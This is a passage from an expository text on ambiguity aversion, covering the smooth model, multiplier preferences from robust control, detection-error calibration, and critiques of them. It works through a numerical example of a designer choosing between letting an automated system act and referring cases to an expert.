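Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gave up the worst case altogether. In their model, the person has a belief μ about which distribution is right. She works out the expected cost of an option under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to each of these expected costs, and averages the results:

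E_μ[ φ( E_P[cost] ) ].

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to ordinary expected cost. An upward-curving φ gives extra weight to high expected costs, so she avoids options whose expected cost varies a lot between distributions.

Klibanoff and colleagues objected that the set in maxmin mixes a person's beliefs with her attitude to ambiguity. Someone who uses a larger set than her neighbour may have less information, more aversion to ambiguity, or both. If we take the set to represent only information, they argue, then everyone has the same extreme attitude and cares only about the worst case. In the smooth model, μ represents beliefs and φ represents attitude to ambiguity.

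The curve φ resembles the squaring that the designer's colleague tried earlier, but it applies at a different stage. The colleague squared the cost of each outcome, which changed the trade-off between catastrophes and referrals even when the error rate was known. The smooth criterion doesn't change that trade-off. If the designer knew that the rate was 0.002, then under every φ, acting alone would rank the same as a certain cost of 2.0. Her answer that one catastrophe is as bad as 400 referrals still holds, and the extra caution depends only on her doubt about the rate.

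The model also reproduces Ellsberg's choices. In an example adapted from Machina and Siniscalchi, a person thinks it equally likely that all 60 unknown balls are black and that all 60 are yellow, and φ squares the expected cost. Bet 1 has an expected cost of 2/3 in both cases, which gives 0.44 after squaring. Bet 2 has an expected cost of 1/3 in one case and 1 in the other, and the squares average 0.56, so she prefers bet 1. The same calculation gives 0.22 for bet 3 and 0.11 for bet 4, so she prefers bet 4.

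For the running example, the natural choice of μ is the designer's belief about the error rate after updating the uniform prior on the audit. A convenient φ is exp(t/β), where t is the expected cost and a smaller β means more aversion to ambiguity. Taking the logarithm of the average and multiplying by β turns the result back into a cost:

β log E_μ[ exp(1,000p/β) ].

For β above 1, this is very nearly −2β log(1 − 1/β). She lets the system act if the figure is below 2.5:

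| β | Cost of acting alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no aversion) | 2.0 | Let the system act |
| 5 | 2.2 | Let the system act |
| 2 | 2.8 | Call the expert |
| 0.5 | About 159 | Call the expert |

The decision changes at a β of about 2.7. She can't look up her own β or estimate it from the audit, because it describes her attitude. In principle she could find it by asking herself which bets on known error rates she considers as good as bets on unknown ones, the way she found her 1 in 400.

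Separating μ from φ by observing choices is harder. Klibanoff and colleagues derived them using bets on which distribution is right, but Machina and Siniscalchi point out that an observer can't always settle such bets. Opening an urn would settle a bet on its contents, but few real problems allow such a check. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derive the model from choices between ordinary options, and study the special case in which the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true distribution. The designer is in this position if her system has one constant error rate, because a long enough audit would reveal it.

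With the exponential φ, minimising the smooth criterion is equivalent to minimising a worst case over alternative beliefs, each penalised by β times its relative entropy from μ, as Bariletto and Ho (2024) explain in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*. At β = 2, the worst-case belief has an average error rate of about 0.004. Acting alone then has an expected loss of 4.0, and subtracting a penalty of 1.2 gives the 2.8 in the table.

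As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the criterion becomes maxmin over every distribution that μ does not exclude. The designer's limit is 1,000, far above the 4.7 she got from the confidence bound, because a uniform prior never completely excludes any error rate, even 100%. The figure has already risen to 159 at β = 0.5, almost entirely because of error rates near 50%. The audit has almost ruled out those rates, but the exponential multiplies them by a factor that more than offsets their low probability. If she had excluded rates above 2% from the start, the figure could not have exceeded 20. A designer who chose the smooth criterion because she distrusted her prior would find that, under strong aversion, her answer depends on the part of the prior she had least reason to believe.

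## Robust control and multiplier preferences

Multiplier preferences came to economics from robust control. They are the variational preferences whose penalty is proportional to relative entropy from a reference distribution. The designer needs to supply only a best guess for that distribution, not a prior over error rates.

### From controllers to monetary policy

A controller is a rule that adjusts an input, such as a valve or an interest rate, as the state of a system changes. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, recount that until about 1975 control theorists assumed their model was correct when looking for the best rule. Some of these rules performed much worse than they should have. The theorists then added similar models to the original and chose the rule that performed best in its worst case across the whole set.

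Part of the mathematics already existed. The standard control problem has a linear system disturbed by random noise, with quadratic costs. The best rule doesn't depend on how large the noise is, a property called certainty equivalence. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, took the exponential of the quadratic cost before averaging, so that large costs could count for much more. The best rule was still linear, but it depended on the size of the noise. Jacobson also showed that such rules solve games with no randomness, in which a second player replaces the noise. This player works against the controller in one game and cooperates in another. Giving extra weight to large costs can therefore produce the same rule as planning for an opponent.

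Hansen and Sargent had a complaint about economic models. Under rational expectations, the people inside a model know it to be true, while the economists who estimate it often doubt it. Hansen and Sargent wanted the people in the model to share those doubts. In their simplest setting, next period's state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + C(w + v),

where x is the current state, u is the policy, w is random noise, and A, B and C are fixed. The remaining term, v, is the error in the model. An imaginary opponent chooses v to do as much harm as possible, but pays a penalty proportional to θ times the square of v. Because v can depend on the history of the system, it can represent dynamics that the model leaves out. If θ is infinite, the opponent can't afford any error, and the problem becomes ordinary control again.

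One test used a small model of monetary policy in which the central bank wants to keep inflation and unemployment steady. The ordinary rule did best when the model was correct. As the model's error grew, two robust rules overtook it.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, extended Jacobson's link to a wide class of problems in continuous time. They obtained the same decisions by making the decision maker more averse to risk, by slanting her beliefs in a particular way, or by giving her an opponent. They welcomed this equivalence because some versions are easier to solve and others easier to interpret. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to justify pessimism by distrust of the probabilities, since plain risk aversion could produce the same behaviour.

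### The worst case as an average of exponentials

The equivalence takes only a few lines to prove when the number of outcomes is finite. Let outcome i have cost cᵢ and probability qᵢ under the reference distribution q. The relative entropy of another distribution p from q is

R(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. The multiplier criterion for an option is the highest value, over all p, of

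Σ pᵢcᵢ − θR(p‖q).

To find it:

1. Let Z = Σ qᵢ exp(cᵢ/θ), and define a new distribution p* by p*ᵢ = qᵢ exp(cᵢ/θ)/Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives cᵢ = θ log(p*ᵢ/qᵢ) + θ log Z.
3. Average both sides under any distribution p. The expected cost is Σ pᵢcᵢ = θ Σ pᵢ log(p*ᵢ/qᵢ) + θ log Z.
4. Subtract the penalty θR(p‖q). The terms in qᵢ cancel, leaving θ log Z − θR(p‖p*).

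Only the last term depends on p. Since relative entropy is never negative, the opponent does best by choosing p = p*, where that term is zero. The penalised worst case is therefore

θ log Z = θ log E_q[exp(cost/θ)],

which is the entropic risk of the option under the reference distribution. The worst-case distribution p* multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(cost/θ) and rescales. Hansen and Sargent, in their later paper on ambiguity and misspecification, pass on a description of this tilting as a statistical version of Murphy's law.

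The effect of the tilting depends on the spread of the costs. If the cost is normally distributed with mean m and variance s², the criterion is m + s²/(2θ), so the penalty for doubt is proportional to the variance. But even a large penalty need not change the decision. Hansen and Sargent consider a forecaster whose cost is the square of her error and whose reference distribution is normal. Her worst-case distribution has a larger variance than the reference, but her best forecast stays the same.

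### The running example

Suppose the reference distribution uses the observed error rate of 0.001. If the system acts alone, Z is 0.999 + 0.001 exp(1,000/θ). At θ = 500 the exponential is e², or about 7.39, so Z is about 1.0064 and the criterion is 500 log 1.0064, or about 3.2. The expert costs 2.5 under every distribution, so the criterion for using the expert is always 2.5.

| θ | Criterion for acting alone | Worst-case error rate | Decision |
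|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.0 | 0.001 | Let the system act |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.0027 | Let the system act |
| 500 | 3.2 | 0.0073 | Call the expert |
| 200 | 27.5 | 0.13 | Call the expert |

The decision changes at a θ of about 617. At θ = 500, the worst-case rate of 0.0073 gives an expected cost of 7.3, and subtracting a penalty of 4.2 gives the 3.2 in the table (the figures here are rounded).

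The reference matters about as much as θ. If the designer starts from her Bayesian estimate of just under 0.002 instead of the observed rate, the criterion at θ = 1,000 rises from 1.7 to 3.4, so she calls the expert.

The criterion also guarantees that, whatever the true distribution p is, her expected cost of acting alone is at most the criterion plus θR(p‖q). At θ = 1,000 this limit is 1.7 plus 1,000 times the relative entropy, and at θ = 500 it is 3.2 plus 500 times the relative entropy. A smaller θ therefore gives a higher limit if the reference q is right, but the limit rises more slowly as p moves further from q.

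One of the designer's worries was that errors might cluster. The opponent could make them cluster, since he may choose any distribution over a whole month of cases, but he never does so if the reference distribution treats cases as independent. Costs add up across cases, so the exponential of the total cost is a product with one factor for each case, and the worst-case distribution keeps the cases independent and only raises the error rate. Clustering would change when the catastrophes happen, but not how many the designer should expect. If ten catastrophes in one day are more than ten times as bad as one, she has to include the extra harm in her costs.

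Instead of penalising distant distributions, she could exclude them by taking the worst case over all distributions within a fixed relative entropy of the reference. This is maxmin with a particular ambiguity set. Hansen and colleagues show that the two approaches are linked, with θ as the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the entropy limit is raised. When the system acts alone, θ = 1,000 corresponds to a limit of about 0.001, and both approaches give a worst-case error rate of 0.0027. But the maxmin designer counts the full expected cost of 2.7 and calls the expert, while the multiplier designer subtracts a penalty of 1.0 and lets the system act. She can't switch from one approach to the other by looking up the matching θ, because the θ that matches a given limit depends on which option she is evaluating.

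### The price of a catastrophe

Since the logarithm is an increasing function, the option with the lowest entropic risk also has the lowest expected cost when each cost is replaced by exp(cost/θ). At θ = 500, this exponential is about 0.0050 higher for a referral than for a case that goes well, and 6.39 higher for a catastrophe, a difference about 1,275 times as large. The criterion therefore ranks her options exactly as expected cost would if one catastrophe were as bad as about 1,275 referrals, instead of the 400 she chose. The figure is about 690 at θ = 1,000 and about 11,700 at θ = 200.

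Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. He added Savage's sure-thing principle to the variational preferences of Maccheroni and colleagues, which allow almost any convex penalty. If at least three separate events matter to the person, the only variational preferences that obey the principle are multiplier preferences, whose penalty is based on relative entropy. Multiplier preferences obey it because the expected value of exp(cost/θ) is a sum over events, so an event in which two options have the same cost adds the same amount to both sums.

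This makes it hard to interpret pessimism as distrust. If a person chooses only between options whose probabilities are her own estimates, nobody can distinguish multiplier preferences from expected cost with a stronger aversion to risk. Strzalecki needs a second source of uncertainty to separate them, such as lotteries with known odds. A person with multiplier preferences ranks those lotteries by plain expected cost and applies the exponential only where the odds are her own estimates.

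Ellsberg's two urns provide such a comparison. Suppose losing a bet costs 1,000 and winning costs nothing. The bet on the 50–50 urn has an expected cost of 500. If the person's best guess about the unknown urn is also 50–50, then at θ = 1,000 the bet on it has an entropic risk of 620, so she finds it as bad as a known 62% chance of losing. Strzalecki suggests measuring θ from gaps like this one. The stakes have to be realistic, because with a loss of 10 the same person would find the unknown urn only as bad as a known 50.1% chance. An experiment with small stakes could easily miss an aversion that would matter greatly in a catastrophe.

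The designer can also use the two sources of uncertainty to answer the double-counting objection. With a θ of 500, she can stand by her figure of 400 referrals, which came from a gamble with known odds, and still act on 1,275 when the error rate is only her best guess. Acting on the higher figure doesn't mean she misreported her costs. Sargent makes a similar point in an interview with Evans and Honkapohja, saying that fear of a wrong model can look like heightened risk aversion in some data but concerns a different question. Still, Strzalecki's theorem only shows that her two figures are compatible. She would need some further reason to treat a best guess of 0.001 as three times as bad as a known rate of 0.001.

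Ellsberg's three-colour urn is harder to explain with multiplier preferences. If the events are the colours drawn, these preferences can't produce the common choices, because those choices violate the sure-thing principle. They can produce the common choices if the events are the possible contents of the urn and the draw from each possible urn is a lottery with known odds. The exponential then applies to the expected cost for each possible urn, as in the smooth model, instead of to the cost of each outcome.

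### Choosing θ by what the data could reveal

Hansen and Sargent proposed in 2001 to choose θ by how easily a statistician could use the data to tell the worst-case distribution from the reference distribution. Each distribution is equally likely to have produced the data, and the statistician picks the one that makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one. It is one half if the two distributions are identical and approaches zero as they become more different. For the monetary policy model, they found a worst case with a detection error probability of one quarter given 147 observations. They thought it reasonable for a central bank to guard against model errors of that size.

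The designer can do the same with her audit of 1,000 cases. An error rate of 0.0073, the worst case at θ = 500, would produce one error or none only about 0.5% of the time. A rate of 0.0027, the worst case at θ = 1,000, would do so about a quarter of the time. The full calculation also includes the opposite mistake:

- **θ = 1,000.** The statistician picks the higher rate if she sees two or more errors. She is wrong about 26% of the time if the true rate is 0.001 and about 25% of the time if it is 0.0027, so the detection error probability is about 25%.
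- **θ = 500.** She picks the higher rate if she sees four or more errors. She is wrong about 2% of the time if the true rate is 0.001 and about 6% of the time if it is 0.0073, so the detection error probability is about 4%.

If the designer adopts the central bank's standard, a detection error probability of 25%, she lets the system act. With a standard of 5% she would call the expert, because the decision changes at about 10%. The standard is a convention, like the 95% confidence bound, and here it determines her decision.

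The method does make her less cautious as evidence accumulates, whereas a fixed θ would not. If the auditors had checked 10,000 cases and found ten errors, the same standard of one quarter would imply a θ of about 2,600, and the criterion for acting alone would fall from 1.7 to 1.2.

Sargent describes the aim as guarding only against errors that are hard to distinguish from the approximating model. This makes sense for a flaw that was already there when the data were collected, because people would probably have noticed a large one. The same reasoning hardly applies to a change that comes afterwards. If next month's cases are much harder than the audited ones, the error rate could be 0.13 even though nothing in the audit indicated it.

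Calibrating θ with a detection error probability also changes what θ means, because its value then depends on the sample size. Strzalecki instead infers θ from a person's choices and treats it as a measure of her attitude. Strzalecki calls the two methods complementary, but they can give different values. If a designer's own choices implied a θ of 500 and the detection error probability implied another value, she would have to decide which to use.

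### Doubting the prior or doubting the model

Hansen and Sargent meant their original criterion for people who fear that their model is wrong. Maccheroni and colleagues and Strzalecki cited it as a motivation for their axioms. But in the later paper, Hansen and Sargent argue that, for a statistician, those axioms describe doubt about the prior rather than the model.

The axioms concern options that give a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. A statistician is uncertain about a parameter, such as the error rate, so Hansen and Sargent treat each possible value as a state. Given the rate, the model supplies the odds of a catastrophe, which are taken as known. A penalty on distributions over states is then a penalty on priors, and it leads to the smooth criterion with an exponential φ. This lets the designer account for the possibility that her prior gives too little weight to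 a rate of 0.004, but not for the possibility that the rate isn't constant.

Hansen and Sargent argue that a broader prior, one that includes models with clustered or changing errors, would not cover the second worry, because the space of possible models is too large. Even the flexible priors of nonparametric Bayesian statistics put all their weight on a topologically small part of that space. Reweighting such a prior can't help, because any model that starts with zero weight still has zero weight afterward.

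Their repair uses two penalties. For each error rate r, the designer first takes a worst case over distributions near the one that r implies, with a penalty θ₁. This gives an entropic risk for each r:

V(r) = θ₁ log(1 − r + r exp(1,000/θ₁)).

She then takes a worst case over priors near her own prior μ, with a penalty θ₂, which gives

θ₂ log E_μ[exp(V(r)/θ₂)].

If μ is her belief after updating the uniform prior on the audit, the results are:

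| What she doubts | θ₁ (model) | θ₂ (prior) | Criterion for acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Infinite | Infinite | 2.0 |
| The prior | Infinite | 5 | 2.2 |
| The model | 1,000 | Infinite | 3.4 |
| Both | 1,000 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Both, with equal penalties | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.4 |

The last row shows why one penalty is not enough. When θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, the formula reduces to entropic risk at her average error rate, so the spread of her beliefs about the rate no longer matters. A θ₂ of 1,000 has almost no effect because it applies to expected costs of a few units, whereas θ₁ applies to the cost of a catastrophe itself. Hansen and Sargent see little reason to merge the two doubts into a single measure.

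They also say that their approach needs further work on its axioms. For a version with a fixed set of priors instead of a second penalty, they point to the axioms of Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues. The case for pessimistic training assumes that multiplier criteria express a rational distrust of probabilities. Strzalecki's axioms support this most directly when the distrust concerns the weights on known models. Supporting the designer's worry about clustered errors or harder cases requires the newer, less settled theory.

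The distinction also affects how she can answer the double-counting objection. If she doubts only the prior, a catastrophe is still worth 400 referrals to her whenever she knows the error rate, as in the smooth model. Doubt about the model changes that trade-off even when she knows the rate, because each rate now has its own worst case. Suppose she were certain that a rate of 0.001 was the right summary of her system but still doubted the model with θ₁ = 500. The criterion for acting alone would be 3.2, as in the original example, and she would again behave as if a catastrophe were worth 1,275 referrals.

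### Sims's criticism

*Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), by the economist Christopher Sims, argues that central banks should not treat this kind of pessimism as an improvement on Savage's theory. Sims accepted that worst-case rules may describe how some people behave, but he denied that this makes them good advice and saw no reason to recommend that policymakers deliberately violate the sure-thing principle. Someone who applies a worst-case rule separately to each problem may make choices that no single set of beliefs can explain, and may therefore accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

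Sims did see a use for worst-case calculations as shortcuts. Such a calculation can produce a prior that the decision maker might not have thought of, and she should then ask whether she believes it and discard it if it makes no sense. A central bank has less excuse for skipping this check than someone buying a washing machine. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, ran this kind of check on four models in use at the European Central Bank. They worked out which priors would justify the policy with the best worst case, and found that these were heavily weighted towards one of the models. The policy performed only moderately worse on average than the alternatives.

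Strzalecki's theorem answers part of the criticism. Multiplier preferences with a fixed reference and a fixed θ obey the sure-thing principle, so Sims's argument applies more directly to maxmin. But Hansen and Sargent treat θ as specific to its context and recalibrate it for each problem, which reintroduces a similar inconsistency. Suppose the designer calibrates θ to 500 for one system and 1,000 for another. In the first system she refers a case with an error rate of 1 in 1,200, while in the second she lets a case with a rate of 1 in 700 go ahead. By her own best guesses, she could prevent more catastrophes with the same number of referrals by moving some from the first system to the second.

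In his interview with Evans and Honkapohja, Sargent gave a different reply. He said that one can always find a distorted model that justifies the robust decision in Bayesian terms after the fact, but not beforehand, because the set of errors that the decision maker fears is too big and she "will not or cannot" put a prior on it. He added that some of Sims's own early work on approximation errors resembled worst-case analysis and had helped inspire the research on robustness.

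This explains why the designer might start with a worst case, but she should still examine the distorted model once she has it. Hansen and Sargent's later paper comes close to Sims's view on this point. It recommends varying the penalties and studying how the worst-case distributions change, to learn which uncertainties matter most. In the running example, the designer could well believe in a rate of 0.0027 after seeing one error in 1,000 cases. She could hardly believe in 0.13, so the 27.5 at θ = 200 should not influence her decision.

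Sims also complained that economists were being careful about the wrong things. The robust policies of the time allowed for errors in a model's coefficients but took more important assumptions for granted. Nobody knew whether inflation affects output in the long run, or how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral that its central bank can't stop. The models ignored the floor on interest rates near zero, which makes such a spiral dangerous. Sims worried that talk of robustness would draw attention away from these questions. He also doubted that worst-case methods were easier to use than explicit probabilities, which others had already put on several kinds of model uncertainty in models just as large.

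Relative entropy has this kind of blind spot because the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives a positive probability to something the reference rules out. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, for example, the opponent can change the average direction in which the system drifts but not its volatility. The designer could be affected much more. If the auditors had found no errors, the observed rate would be zero, and so would the criterion for acting alone, however small she made θ. Her Bayesian estimate would still be about 0.001, which avoids the problem for catastrophes she has thought of, but not for a kind of failure that her model leaves out.

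## Is aversion to ambiguity rational?

Axioms can characterize the choices a maxmin or multiplier agent makes, but they can't establish whether anyone should choose that way. The case for pessimistic training depends on its third premise, that distrust of one's probabilities can make pessimism rational. Savage's followers reject this premise because agents who act on it typically violate the sure-thing principle. Defenders of the premise reply that obeying the principle can require an agent to make up probabilities.

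### Probabilities without evidence

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". For all the listener knows, these could be enzymes, pieces of ancient grammar or objects in algebra. A Bayesian must still assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. One half looks neutral. But all abordites could instead be cydophines, the two groups could have no members in common, or they could be logically independent. Treating these three possibilities and the original claim alike gives one quarter.

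Savage's axioms allow any of these numbers. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom and never change her mind. Gilboa and colleagues compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a person could obey by being equally cruel to everyone. They think rational beliefs must also fit the evidence and, by a higher standard, be justifiable by the person who holds them. When the evidence doesn't single out one probability, nobody can meet both that higher standard and all of Savage's axioms.

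Gilboa and colleagues' main example is a health official who must decide whether newborn babies should get an additional vaccine. It would prevent deaths from a virus but cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. They argue that it would be irrational for her to pick a prior arbitrarily and then act on it. She could instead follow a default or prepare for the worst case. Defaults favour the status quo and the worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle, so they don't call either option perfectly rational, but they claim that violating the principle can be less irrational than inventing a number and taking it seriously.

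More data doesn't always remove ambiguity. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, looked up the risk of heart disease for an imaginary 70-year-old smoker named John on five medical websites. The estimates of his ten-year risk were 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. They differ because researchers have to choose their variables, data and methods. If John settles on 25%, he should be able to explain why he trusts that figure when equally competent people would estimate twice the risk.

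The designer is better informed than the listener, but she has a version of John's problem. Under her uniform prior, acting alone had an expected cost of 2.0. Suppose she instead remembered that earlier systems failed about once in 100 cases, and gave that memory as much weight as 300 audited cases. Acting alone would then have an expected cost of about 3.1, and she would call the expert. She could defend either prior, and her decision depends on which one she uses.

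Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe how a maxmin agent might settle such cases. They call a decision objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. In a later version, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, an option is objectively better if it does at least as well under every prior in her set, and subjectively better if it has the better worst case. With error rates from 0.0005 to 0.004 in her set, the expected cost of acting alone ranges from 0.5 to 4.0, so the designer can't prove that it is better or worse than the expert's 2.5. The worst-case rule favours the expert. But nobody could prove her wrong if she instead used her Bayesian estimate of 2.0 and chose acting alone, so this argument shows only that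 caution is permissible.

The sure-thing principle may also be less compelling in some problems than in others. Gilboa and colleagues point out that in Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the proof that people violate the principle relies on events such as "a black ball from the first urn and a red one from the second, or the reverse". Nobody observes such an event, because each person draws from only one urn. In the three-colour problem, the proof relies only on the event that the ball is yellow, which anyone can check. The main objections to ambiguity aversion use the three-colour urn, so this excuse for violating the principle does not apply to them.

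### Paying not to know

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein set out these objections in full in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published a year later as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They borrowed their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it after someone explains its implications to her. Savage seemed to pass this test, because he kept his Ellsberg choices on reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that he and others who did the same hadn't seen the worst implications, which appear only when information arrives between choices.

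Ellsberg's three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A maxmin agent wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is yellow, and she also wins $100 if the ball is the colour she picks, either red or black. She values money in proportion to its amount, and her set of priors allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60.

1. Suppose she has to pick immediately. Picking black gives her a bet on black or yellow, which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix. Picking red gives her a bet on red or yellow, which might win with a probability of only 1/3. She picks black, and the bet is worth about $67 to her.
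2. Suppose instead that she first learns that the ball is not yellow, and updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. With b black balls in the urn, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she picks red.
3. Now suppose she knows in advance that someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow. She foresees that she will win if it is and bet on red if it isn't. That amounts to a bet on red or yellow, which is worth only about $33 to her today.

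She would therefore pay up to a third of the prize to avoid learning a true and relevant fact. A Bayesian would never do this, because if she thought black more likely than red at the start, she would still think so after learning that the ball wasn't yellow. The maxmin agent changes her mind because her bet on black or yellow covered exactly 60 balls, but once yellow is ruled out, it covers only an unknown number of black ones.

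An agent who doesn't foresee the switch does even worse. Suppose she holds the bet on red or yellow, and someone offers her, for $1, the right to change red to black after she hears whether the ball is yellow. She buys it because she plans to make the change. But if she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she prefers to keep red. She ends up with her original bet and $1 less, whichever ball is drawn.

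Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that ambiguity aversion can make a statistician prefer not to look at her data, which they think should embarrass her. This objection directly challenges the third premise, since it is about whether the attitude is rational at all. It is also awkward for the usual defence of ambiguity aversion, which starts from the scarcity of reliable information.

### Sunk costs and shifting beliefs

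The agent could avoid the switch by making a plan and sticking to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost example is meant to challenge this solution. In a version with Ellsberg's $100 prize, yellow pays only if the agent has paid a fee in advance. She then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black.

If she pays the fee, her best plan is to bet on black, which is worth $67 minus the fee. If she doesn't, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth $33. So she pays a fee of $30 and later bets on black, but she refuses a fee of $40 and later bets on red. Yet after she hears "not yellow", her situation is the same in both cases, because she can win $100 by betting on the right colour and the fee is already spent or saved. The objection relies on consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

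Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the sunk cost is a distraction. If the fee were zero, an agent who had to follow each branch in turn would still plan to bet on black in one and on red in the other, because the amount that yellow would have paid influences her. This correction is fair, but her bet still depends on a prize she can no longer win.

She also has to adjust her beliefs to fit the plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed rules that do this by discarding the distributions that would make her abandon it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein calculate that, with the $30 fee, she has to drop every distribution in which black has a probability below 1/6. After the news, her probability of black then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, which makes black no worse than red. If she hadn't paid the fee, she would have kept the whole set, and her probability of black after the same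 news would have ranged from 0 to 2/3.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that such a set does not represent beliefs, because it changes in response to what the agent wanted to do, and beliefs should change only in response to facts. In Savage's theory, an agent makes the same choices whether she plans everything in advance or waits and updates when the news arrives. A maxmin agent generally has to choose between the two approaches. This objection concerns the fourth premise, that maxmin and multiplier criteria express distrust of one's probabilities. If the set is partly a record of the agent's plans and tastes, she can't use it as a description of what she doesn't know.

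Al-Najjar and Weinstein also question the evidence from Ellsberg's experiments. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more about the odds than those who accept them, and may even be able to change the odds, so being suspicious of unknown odds is a good habit. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think subjects carry this habit into the laboratory, where nobody is trying to cheat them. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many people in so many countries are making this mistake, and cites experiments designed to control for it.

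Even if Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right about the laboratory experiments, their explanation supports pessimism in some practical cases. If people can search for inputs that make the designer's system fail, she faces opponents who affect the odds, and she can use ordinary game theory to plan against them without any special attitude to ambiguity. If her inputs come from customers who gain nothing from the system's errors, the same argument gives her no reason for caution.

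### Planning for one's own later choices

Siniscalchi's title refers to a trade-off between three properties of a theory: allowing every kind of ambiguity attitude, satisfying consequentialism, and guaranteeing dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent later carries out the plan she first thought best. A theory can have any two of these, but not all three. Al-Najjar and Weinstein insist on consequentialism and dynamic consistency, so they have to give up ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency.

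Siniscalchi's agent predicts what she will do at each later point and chooses the best plan among those she will actually follow. This protects her from losing the $1, but she still pays not to hear about the yellow ball. Siniscalchi argues that she is paying to commit to a choice based on her present preferences, since if she waited for the news she would choose with her later ones. On his account, the payment doesn't show a dislike of information.

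To separate the two, he changes the example. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent who picks without news would now have only two options, a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins only on black. If she hears whether the ball is yellow, she can choose separately in each case. If she could commit to a plan, she would bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black when it isn't. That plan is worth $67, compared with $33 for the best bet without news, so the information is worth up to $33 to her. Without commitment, she would switch to red again, and the information would be worth nothing. Information never makes an agent who can commit to a plan worse off, because she can always plan to ignore it.

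Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who flushes away her cigarettes is protecting herself from an addiction she can't reason away, whereas the ambiguity-averse agent is protecting herself from her own way of thinking about uncertainty, which she could change. Siniscalchi sees no objective way to separate legitimate urges from illegitimate ones. He says that if the agent has thought everything through and still has these preferences, a theorist has to accept them.

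That may be the right attitude towards a person. It is less convincing for someone writing a machine's objective, because the machine has no preferences yet and she can choose any she likes. She would need a positive reason to give it preferences it will later act against.

People differ in how they handle the conflict. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment that rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. The researchers sorted those whose choices did not fit expected utility into resolute people, who stick to their plans; sophisticated people, who foresee that they will switch; and naive people, who don't foresee it.

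### Rectangular sets

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed instead to enlarge the set of distributions until the conflict disappears. Any distribution over the three colours is determined by two probabilities, the probability that the ball is yellow and the probability that it is red if it isn't yellow. A set is rectangular if it pairs every value of the first probability that occurs in it with every value of the second.

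The urn's set isn't rectangular, because the number of yellow balls fixes both parts. If there are no yellow balls, for example, the probability of red must be 1/3. If all 60 unknown balls are yellow, then a ball that isn't yellow must be red. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to combine any probability of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with any probability of red, given "not yellow", from 1/3 to 1. Her worst-case chances of winning become:

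| Bet wins on | Original set | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

She now picks red from the start, keeps to it after the news, and wouldn't pay to avoid hearing it. But although she knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red, her new set includes distributions in which red has a probability of 1/9 or 1. With this set, she also no longer prefers the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow, which is one of the two choices that the theory was meant to explain.

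Whether a set needs enlarging also depends on what the agent will learn. If she were going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, since every distribution in it gives red a probability of 1/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that a theory of rational choice shouldn't work only for convenient kinds of information.

Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, note that Epstein and Schneider themselves distinguished the distributions an agent considers possible from the larger set that represents her preferences. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, and Sims later recommended, asking whether the worst-case distribution is believable. The larger set interferes with this check because its worst case can be a distribution she considers impossible. In the urn example, the worst case in the larger set for the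 bet on black or yellow is that the ball is certain to be red, which she knows to be false.

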